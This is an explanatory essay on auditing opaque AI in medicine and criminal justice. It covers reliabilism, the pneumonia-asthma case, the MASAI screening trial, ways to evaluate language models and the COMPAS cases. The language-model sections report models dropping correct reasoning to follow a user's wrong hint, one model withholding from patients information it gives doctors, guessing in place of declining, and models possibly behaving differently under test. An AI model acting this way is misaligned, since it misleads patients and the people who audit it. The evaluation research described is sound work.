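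London adds that doctors' judgement is also opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a frail patient often can't say exactly how much each fact counted. London argues that if people accept this from doctors, they shouldn't choose a less accurate model just because it is simpler, since its extra errors would harm patients. He wants prospective trials that compare a system with current care, because he doesn't think a good score on old records is enough. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which it has passed such a trial.

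Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, use the theory of knowledge to reach a similar conclusion. They assume that a doctor needs reliable knowledge before treating anyone. They argue that explanation methods can't supply it, because an explanation such as a heat map also comes from an algorithm, which the doctor would need a reason to trust. They instead propose "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing an output if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

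Suppose a program calculates chemotherapy doses. On this view, an oncologist can trust a dose if the developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data, and if its results don't depend on quirks of the model. Expert judgement and a history of successful use also count. Testers can check explanation methods for reliability too, which weakens the argument against heat maps. Durán and Jongsma partly accept this, since they would count transparency as one more sign of reliability.

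They also deny that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects. The prediction doesn't show which doctor is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and begin with this gap between belief and action. Other commentators doubted that reliabilism could replace transparency, and Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, acknowledge this as one of the most prominent worries.

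It is also unclear what kind of record makes a system reliable. Beisbart thinks people are justified in believing AlphaFold 2's next prediction of a protein's shape because so many of its earlier predictions agreed well with data. But Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that predictive accuracy alone isn't enough. His example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954 on about 1,850 photographs. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests it had found a real pattern in the photographs.

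Durán says that this doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal because of their face. The labels also recorded who was wanted or convicted, not who had committed a crime. For Durán, reliability depends partly on how people designed and maintained a system, and on whether it meets the standards of the relevant science. An auditor who takes this view has to check whether the target variable makes sense, as well as the error rate.

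### Is a model like a drug?

The comparison with lithium is only partly sound. A lithium tablet has the same composition in every hospital, and human bodies handle it in broadly similar ways. A model's weights can also stay constant, but its accuracy can change from one hospital to the next, as the hip-fracture system's did between Adelaide and Stanford. Patients differ in their response to lithium too, but doctors know that kidney function matters and can measure the drug in the blood. They have no comparable list of the factors that affect a neural network's accuracy.

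*A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which London co-wrote, offers a better version of the comparison with drugs. A drug does no good unless doctors know which disease it treats, what dose and schedule to use, and which patients it would harm. A model likewise needs a defined task, a cut-off, results for different groups, stated limits and a plan for monitoring. McCradden and colleagues want trials to test this whole package.

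IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for eye disease. The FDA approved it after a large study of its diagnostic accuracy, but that study didn't test whether patients fared better. This matters because one review found that two-fifths of the AI tools tested in clinical trials did not outperform standard care.

Updates also complicate the comparison with drugs. A company that changed a drug's active ingredient would have a new drug to test, whereas software companies change their models regularly. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms, on 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The newer version was better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 against 0.908. It gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had found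 at screening, up from 87.1%.

Another 200 cancers were found only after the screening. The old version gave 90 of them the highest score and the new version gave 89. Although these totals were nearly equal, 23 cancers had moved up to the highest score and 24 had dropped below it. A trial of the old version is therefore useful but indirect evidence about the new one, even where the averages match.

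### What the pneumonia model had learned

In the 1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another model learned readable rules from the same records, and one of those rules was that asthma lowered the risk of death. Rich Caruana and colleagues later made the case famous.

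Pneumonia patients with asthma really were less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping asthma patients alive. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could find it there and remove it, so the team chose a simpler model.

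No accuracy test on the hospitals' records could have revealed the problem. The asthma patients in the test data had received intensive care too, so the predictions of low risk were correct. Finding the problem required someone who could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

London replies that the model was right about the risk of death under usual care. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could do without that care. He recommends validating a model for the exact decision it will inform. If a prospective trial had let the model influence admissions, asthma patients would have gone home and some would have become worse, so the researchers might have noticed the problem.

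They might also have missed it. Suppose the model guides the care of 2,000 patients in a trial, 100 of them with asthma, and sending those 100 home raises their risk of death from 5% to 15%. That would cause ten extra deaths. If about 200 of the 2,000 would have died anyway, chance alone could easily change the total by more than ten. The researchers would have to examine the asthma patients separately to find the fault, and by then ten people would have died from something a doctor could have spotted by reading the rule.

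Inspection has limits too. Doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they already understood asthma. When a model links death to something medicine knows little about, someone inspecting it can't tell whether the link is a discovery or a result of how hospitals treated patients.

### The MASAI trial

Breast screening provides strong evidence for relying on an opaque system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an older version of the Transpara software scored each mammogram to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

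The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI-supported method would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could be due to chance.

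Other results were clearer. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

The extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 are harder to interpret. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, and others might never have harmed anyone. The panel sees a benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small tumours grow too slowly to matter. Data on deaths from breast cancer would settle the question, but the published outcomes do not include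 them.

The radiologists in MASAI didn't need to know how the software calculated its scores, but at least one of them read every mammogram and could examine the areas the software had marked. The trial supports this combination of software and radiologists in a Swedish screening programme, but doesn't show that the software could work alone.

In ScreenTrustMRI, a newer trial described in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026), doctors relied more heavily on the AI's judgement, using it to select women at high risk of cancer whose mammograms had been negative. Those who then had an MRI scan had a more than fivefold lower rate of "early detection failure". MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The comparison shows that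 MRI helped the women the AI selected, but not that the AI selects better than a simpler rule based on, say, age and family history.

### Must an interpretable model be less accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects the common assumption that the most accurate models are always the hardest to understand. If it is correct, a hospital must choose between accuracy and ease of understanding, and London's argument supports choosing accuracy.

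Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that people can follow. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be as complicated as the model, so a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also distrust explanations, which they think are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. But they conclude that hospitals should insist on rigorous validation rather than give up opaque models. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies to such critics that even an approximate explanation can help doctors understand a system and justify their decisions.

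Rudin's case is strongest for tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or blood pressure. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she wrote with David Carlson, doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and complains that most developers don't even try to build an interpretable model. Caruana and colleagues did try. In 2015 they returned to the pneumonia problem with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fact:

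log-odds of death = b + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + f₃(asthma) + …

Here b is a starting value and each f is a curve or a number that a doctor can look at on its own. The model also included a few terms for pairs of facts. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods the team tried, so they would no longer have needed to choose a less accurate model, as happened in the 1990s. Doctors could see that asthma lowered the score and could correct that term. They could also see that a history of chest pain lowered it, probably for a similar reason.

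One dataset can't prove that this always works, and a sum of 3,000 curves would be no easier to follow than a neural network. Readers may also mistake the curves for causal effects. But a developer can train an interpretable model on the same table with little effort and report the difference in accuracy. A hospital or bank about to buy an opaque model for tabular data should ask for that comparison.

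Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing. A network first has to turn millions of pixels into features, and people usually can't interpret that step. In 2021, Alina Barnett and colleagues built a network for mammograms that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases by comparing parts of a new image with parts of old ones. A radiologist can judge whether two parts look alike, but can't tell why the network considered them similar. Rudin herself says only that interpretable models could "potentially" replace black boxes in computer vision.

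With text, the sacrifice is often large. A model that gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights is easy to understand. But it would give the same score to "possible fracture, no infection" and "possible infection, no fracture", because they contain the same words. The current systems that handle such differences well are large neural networks, and requiring full interpretability would usually amount to banning them.

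Even a readable model may not help the person who uses it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes an experiment, which Ghassemi cites, in which people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when they could not. This is a reason not to rely on busy doctors to inspect each prediction. It is a weaker objection to having an auditor read the model before anyone uses it, which is how the asthma rule came to light.

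### Can experienced users fill the gap?

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) put more weight on the judgement of the person who uses the system. They argue that the default should be not to use an opaque system, with exceptions only when it clearly improves results or saves effort. Most of their examples are military, but they say the argument also applies to medicine, with some changes.

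Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that tiredness and overload use up. A commander who can handle the present threat but not a second one may have good reason to hand some tasks to an opaque system, after looking for a more predictable system or a capable subordinate. They also think users can get to know a system without understanding how it works, much as a handler learns to read an animal. An experienced user would sense when the system was near its limits.

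This suits tasks in which mistakes soon become obvious, but breast screening is not one of them. At the rates in MASAI, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms a year could expect about eight interval cancers with AI support and nine without it, and might not hear of them for two years. Nobody could tell from that experience whether the software was helping. Tired people may also struggle to judge how tired they are. Wood and Rebera accept that some people lack the self-knowledge for this, and say that superiors should not let those people use opaque systems.

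### Reasons for the person affected

Suppose a bank's opaque model is right about 95 of every 100 applicants it rejects. The bank has good evidence that its rejections are usually correct, but the five applicants it wrongly rejected need to know what counted against them, and they can't learn that from the 95% figure. If the bank's records include a debt that belongs to someone else, for example, the applicant can correct the mistake only if the bank mentions the debt.

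American law recognises this interest in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. A lender that uses an opaque model has to get those reasons from an explanation method, which may misdescribe what the model did. Judges who rely on criminal risk scores face a similar problem, because they have to justify their decisions to defendants.

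There is less agreement about medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, quotes writers who ask how patients can trust their lives to a process nobody can follow. Others reply that doctors need only be satisfied that a system is accurate and reliable, and that patients trust technology their doctors recommend.

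Durán and Jongsma think doctors should be able to explain what a recommendation means for the patient, but needn't explain the algorithm. A system that ranks treatments by how long they extend life might suit one patient but not another who mainly wants to avoid suffering. They think the threat to the patient's autonomy comes from having no choice, so the system should offer several suitable treatments, and the doctor should discuss their risks.

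That works when the doctor has independent grounds for the diagnosis. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium can't say exactly how it works, but can name the symptoms that led to the prescription and describe how similar patients fared. If the diagnosis comes from an opaque system, the doctor may have no such reasons to give. In breast screening, a radiologist can point to a shadow on the image and offer a biopsy, which provides evidence the patient can understand. A loan applicant rejected by a model usually has no similar way to check the decision. Loan decisions also rely mainly on tabular data, so lenders can often use an interpretable model with little loss of accuracy. They should have to justify using an opaque one.

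## What changes when the system is a language model?

Unlike a fracture detector, which takes an X-ray and returns a score, a language model takes any text and writes a reply. A hospital can therefore use one program to summarise records, draft letters and answer questions about drug doses. Developers train such models to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then adjust them to give more useful replies. An auditor can still test them on local cases, but must design the tests differently.

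### Why the usual checks fall short

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and a good result on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care*, tested 30 models on six stages of care, using the records of 405 patients with a cancer that starts behind the nose. The models' decisions scored between 57 and 95 out of 100 for quality on diagnosis, but only between 9 and 56 on working out how far the cancer had spread. A hospital that tested a model only on diagnosis would not have learned that it was worse at judging the cancer's spread.

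Sensitivity and specificity require one correct label per case, but two good discharge letters may have no sentences in common. Comparing the model's letter with a doctor's doesn't solve this, because doctors' notes have faults too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes from public test collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 7 in one collection and 11 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a concise note can reasonably omit some details. But a tester who treated such notes as perfect would mark some correct AI notes as wrong.

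The same question can also produce different answers, because these models usually choose each word partly at random. Small changes in the question's wording can affect the answer more than this randomness does.

The training data is another obstacle. A hospital won't be able to learn from a datasheet for a large part of the internet which patients the data represents. Published test questions may also have been in the training data, in which case a high score could reflect memory. But models don't always score higher on published questions. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, 86 models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the secret ones.

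Finally, most hospitals use these models over the internet, so the developer can replace a model without the hospital doing anything. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol in September 2026, after seven days. GPT-6.2 Sol followed in November and scored higher overall than its predecessor, but it was more likely to leave out key facts when answering questions about software, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A hospital's summaries could likewise get worse after an update that raises the model's overall score.

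### Tasks, cases and scoring criteria

Since the developer doesn't supply a narrow intended use, the hospital has to write one for each task. An example is "draft a summary of a hospital stay from the notes and test results, which a hospital doctor will correct before sending it to the patient's family doctor". Each task needs its own test and approval decision, and approval for summaries shouldn't extend to questions about doses.

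The test cases should be real, local and unpublished, and should include the long, badly organised records that staff struggle with. The model should receive only the information a doctor would have had at the time, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, because later notes may name the diagnosis.

Doctors then write a list of criteria for each case, called a rubric, before they see any of the model's answers. The criteria should name particular facts. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in each of many answers to medical questions, and an AI model scored the original and altered versions against existing rubrics. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, a public test with criteria written by physicians, the original had a 0.60 chance of outscoring the altered version, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. Yet clinicians who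 checked a sample judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics missed most often. An answer can meet the criterion "recommends paracetamol" whether the dose is one gram or a hundred. A criterion such as "gives no more than one gram per dose" would catch the error, but nobody can foresee every mistake, so a clinician should also read the answers for false statements that the criteria don't cover. Farrow and colleagues tried automating this by checking each claim against search results. The method caught about 78% of the planted errors that the rubrics missed. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody established how many of the flagged claims were real mistakes.

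Audits need separate criteria for omissions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes from several studies that models leave out something necessary more often than they state something false, and that omissions are clinically more dangerous. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) scored GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases, using 184 criteria that a clinician had weighted by importance. The models met 80–90% of the least important criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones, and all three failed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria. Because the cases were deliberately hard and there were only five, the study can't show how often such failures occur in ordinary practice. All three models also have successors.

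The result shows why a simple percentage is misleading. A reply that meets 19 of 20 criteria scores 95%, even if the missing item is "go to the emergency department now". The review of rubrics recommends capping the score so that a reply with a safety-critical omission can't score well, however many other criteria it meets.

### Repeating each case

Suppose a hospital wants a model to read referral letters and decide which patients need an urgent appointment. Doctors agree on the right answer for 100 letters, and a tester submits each letter to the model five times.

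| Number of letters | Correct answers out of five |
|---|---|
| 76 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 |

The model gave 440 correct answers out of 500, an average accuracy of 88%. It was right all five times on only 76% of the letters and at least once on 94%. It gave the same answer all five times, right or wrong, on 82%. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical records, uses these measures together because an average doesn't show whether a model's answers vary or are consistently wrong. The six letters the model always got wrong may have something in common that an auditor could find, but for the 18 on which its answers varied, the patient's priority depends on chance.

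Suppose the hospital requires 90% accuracy and runs the test once. If the rates in the table are the true ones, the model has about a 21% chance of passing. If a vendor ran the test five times and showed the hospital only the best result, the model would have about a 69% chance of passing.

Running the model repeatedly on the same letters is no substitute for testing it on more letters. Based on these 100 letters, its average accuracy on all the hospital's letters could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 93%. If a test of 500 different letters gave the same average, the range would narrow to about 85–91%.

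Real models vary from run to run. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 twice, with the same procedure, to select records for a literature review. The first run found 261 of the 316 eligible records and the second found 262, but 29 records appeared in only one of the two selections. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on clinical questions. The model gave identical answers in all five runs for 30% to 75% of the questions, depending on the test and the way the model worked.

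Some systems also take actions, such as ordering a blood test or a drug. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that earlier medical studies of repeatability scored only single replies, such as an exam answer or a summary. An auditor of a system that acts should compare the details of the orders across runs, since two runs could both place an order successfully but for different doses.

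The tester should also vary the wording, using requests that staff have typed. Zhang and colleagues presented each case with a focused request, a broad one and a detailed checklist. All 30 models made worse decisions with the broad request. The checklist improved decisions, but the models followed the patient's record and the safety requirements less closely. A hospital that gives staff a standard checklist therefore has to test for those side effects.

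A language model's answer can also depend on who appears to be asking. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) put 60 clinical scenarios to six models, posing sometimes as a doctor and sometimes as a patient. Claude Opus gave doctors information that it withheld from patients. If both groups will use a product, the audit needs test cases from both.

### Fixing the version and the settings

An auditor of a language model should record its instructions, the documents it can search and its technical settings, as well as its version. The contract should name the version and require notice before it changes. A setting that looks trivial can ruin the results. In Gringras's test, GPT-5.2 returned no text for a third of the doctors' requests, almost always because it had used up the length limit before it wrote an answer.

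If a supplier won't keep a version available, the hospital can set aside 50 of its own cases and rerun them every week and after every announced change. A test this small will reveal only large changes, but that's better than learning about those changes from patients. A model may also behave differently under test than in use, so staff should keep checking a sample of its live replies.

### Do the cited sources support the answer?

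Many medical AI products attach references to their answers. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes three things to check: that the source exists and contains the claim, that the model has interpreted the source correctly, and that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Invented sources, which have embarrassed lawyers in court, are the easiest fault to catch. To judge the conclusion, the doctor may have to redo most of the work.

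Ashoo, an emergency physician who writes a newsletter on medical AI, cites a 2026 study in which evidence supported only 60–65% of what GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 wrote in medical assessments. The range was surprisingly narrow, given that GPT-3.5 is several years older than GPT-5. None of the three is a current model, so a hospital should measure the rate for its own product.

Checking is easier when the model quotes its sources word for word, because ordinary software can then confirm that each quotation is real. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this on clinical claims in three rounds. GPT-5.4 supplied exact quotations for about 98% of its claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for about 94%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only 56–59% and GPT-4.1 mini for 35–39%. An exact quotation can still mislead. For example, a model might recommend a drug for an 85-year-old woman and accurately quote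 a trial that excluded everyone over 75.

### How often do models guess?

A doctor who doesn't know an answer can look it up, but a model may give a false answer that looks just like a true one. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of whether models decline to answer questions they can't answer correctly. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version leaves out those that had become too easy. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

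Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate in October 2026 at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which readers can use to estimate the shares of right and wrong answers.

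| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gives the most correct answers, but when it can't answer correctly, it guesses more often than not. Whether it is a better choice than Gemini 4 Carbon depends on the harm of a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k* points, Fable scores 79 − 12*k* and Carbon scores 58 − 5*k*. These scores are equal when *k* is 3, so Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good.

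The rate also depends on the settings. Carbon's was 11% at high effort and about 4% at medium effort. The test measures general factual recall, whereas a hospital's product may search the hospital's own guidelines before it answers. The auditor should therefore include local questions that the guidelines don't answer and cases that lack a vital fact, then count how often the model guesses.

### Do the written reasons describe how the model reached its answer?

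A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose, but it produces the explanation the same way it produces the rest of its reply, by predicting suitable words. It may therefore write a good argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Ashoo notes that a doctor who reviews the explanation may be assessing a plausible story rather than a record of what the model did.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. These steps influence the answer, because the model predicts each new word from the text so far, but other things in the request can influence it too. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) gave models 500 school mathematics problems with a confident but wrong hint from the user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 95.4%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.2% to 90.2%. The models often worked out the correct answer in their written steps and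 then gave the user's wrong one. On questions about cause and effect, which are closer to medical judgement, they abandoned correct answers under pressure 30% of the time, compared with 2% in mathematics.

Chang and Geng also had a second model check whether the steps supported the conclusion, without telling it the right answer. After this check, Llama's accuracy rose to 96.6%. These are older models, and newer ones may resist such hints better, but the experiment shows that a model's answer does not always follow from its stated reasoning.

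A careful reader can see that kind of mismatch, but the hint's influence is harder to notice when the written steps lead smoothly to the wrong answer and never mention the hint. An auditor can test for this without access to the weights by submitting a case several times as it stands and several times with an added remark, such as "the consultant thinks this is viral". If the remark regularly changes the diagnosis but the written reasons don't mention it, those reasons leave out something that affected the answer.

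Doctors can still treat a model's written reasons as an argument to check. If a model recommends a scan because the patient has lost eight kilograms, the doctor can look up the patient's weight. But the doctor can't conclude that the model would have answered differently if the weight had been stable.

### Can AI judges do the scoring?

A test that runs 100 cases five times each and scores every answer on 20 criteria requires 10,000 judgements. At 30 seconds each, they would take a doctor more than 80 hours. Testers therefore often use a second language model, called an AI judge, to score the answers.

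AI judges can work well when the criteria specify what to look for. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three AI judges agreed with the expert on 93–95% of 552 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Gringras found that an AI judge agreed with physicians about omissions roughly as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

Without such a list, judges rarely notice what is missing. Fox and colleagues removed facts from some clinical notes and added or altered facts in others, then tested eight designs of judge. The chance of a judge scoring the flawed note below the intact one was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or letting several judges vote didn't solve the problem. Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive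 of two such methods still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

The choice of judge model also affects the result. When Chang and Geng used GPT-4o as the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to resist bad criticism. Rescoring the same responses with GPT-5.2, a stronger judge, showed that Claude often gave in to it.

Some developers calibrate their AI judges to expert opinion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the method used by Forum AI, a company that builds such judges. Senior experts explain how they assess a set of answers, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label examples. Engineers adjust the judge until it reproduces those labels, then test it on examples they held back.

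The company first applied its approach to news. Its calibrated judge scored 0.79 for agreement with the experts at spotting poor sources, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two AI systems that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. But the judge's ratings of whole answers correlated only 0.37 with the experts' ratings. A hospital would need evidence from medicine before relying on this approach, and the company says the panel and the standards would have to be rebuilt for each new field.

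A calibrated judge also reproduces its experts' opinions. If every doctor on the panel learned the same outdated treatment, the judge will mark down a model that recommends the newer one and still score highly on agreement with the panel. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might set different standards. They also settle disagreements by a senior expert's decision or a majority vote. Suppose three of five cardiologists would order a scan and two would wait. The judge is calibrated to treat ordering the scan as correct, and may penalise an answer that accurately describes both options. The hospital can keep the original votes and leave such cases out of the pass mark.

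A hospital can test a judge much as it tests the model. Clinicians score a random sample of answers, including some that the judge passed, without seeing the judge's scores. They can also change a dose in 50 good answers, delete a warning from another 50, and count how many of each fault the judge catches. Planted faults are especially useful because the tester knows where they are, whereas clinicians reading unmarked text can miss most of its false statements. If the judge catches 45 of the 50 wrong doses but only 15 of the 50 missing warnings, it can score the doses, but clinicians will have to check the warnings.

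## What should a judge check?

Judges sometimes use AI systems themselves, as when they read a computed risk score before passing sentence, which puts them in much the same position as a doctor with a fracture detector. At other times they have to rule on evidence that a system produced for someone else, such as a DNA match that the prosecution wants a jury to see. They then have the help of two opposing parties, each with a reason to look for faults in the other's material.

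### A secret score at sentencing

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The state's sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe (now Equivant). COMPAS uses a person's criminal record and answers to a questionnaire to rate their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. It rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

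Loomis couldn't find out how the program had weighed his answers because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He also argued that a score based on data about other people denied him an individual sentence, and that the program should not have taken his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that Loomis could check the questions and answers printed in the report, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. It accepted the use of sex because it made the predictions more accurate. But it also limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. A score may help them decide whether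 a person can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it doesn't settle the question. Every sentencing report with a COMPAS score must also carry five written warnings:

- The company has used trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk.
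- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These warnings are sensible, but a 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that they don't tell judges how far to discount a score. A judge who reads that "some studies" suggest bias still can't tell whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or ignore it. The court itself had trouble understanding the program. The majority refused to let Northpointe file a brief explaining it, though Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that she would have allowed it.

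The court was also too optimistic that defendants could check their answers. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole despite an excellent record. He discovered that one answer on his COMPAS form was wrong, but he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score because the weights were secret.

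### The dispute over COMPAS and race

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis decision, the news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime over the next two years. They counted anyone with a score of 5 or more as flagged.

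| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who were charged again | 63% | 59% |
| Share of people not charged again who had been flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people charged again who had not been flagged | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica emphasised the third row, which shows that among people who stayed out of trouble, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe replied with the second row, which shows that a flag was about equally likely to be right for either group, so a judge could interpret it the same way whatever the defendant's race.

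The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why both could be correct. Any tool that sorts people into flagged and unflagged obeys this equation:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

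Suppose a tool has a false negative rate of 0.35 and a positive predictive value of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend. The tool flags 65% of them, or 325 people. Those 325 are 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group, the base rate is 0.4. The tool flags 260 of the 400 reoffenders and about 173 of the 600 others, a false positive rate of 29%.

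No imperfect tool, however it works, can have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in two groups with different base rates. In this example, the developer could reduce the first group's false positive rate to 29% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then miss 57% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores in 2016.

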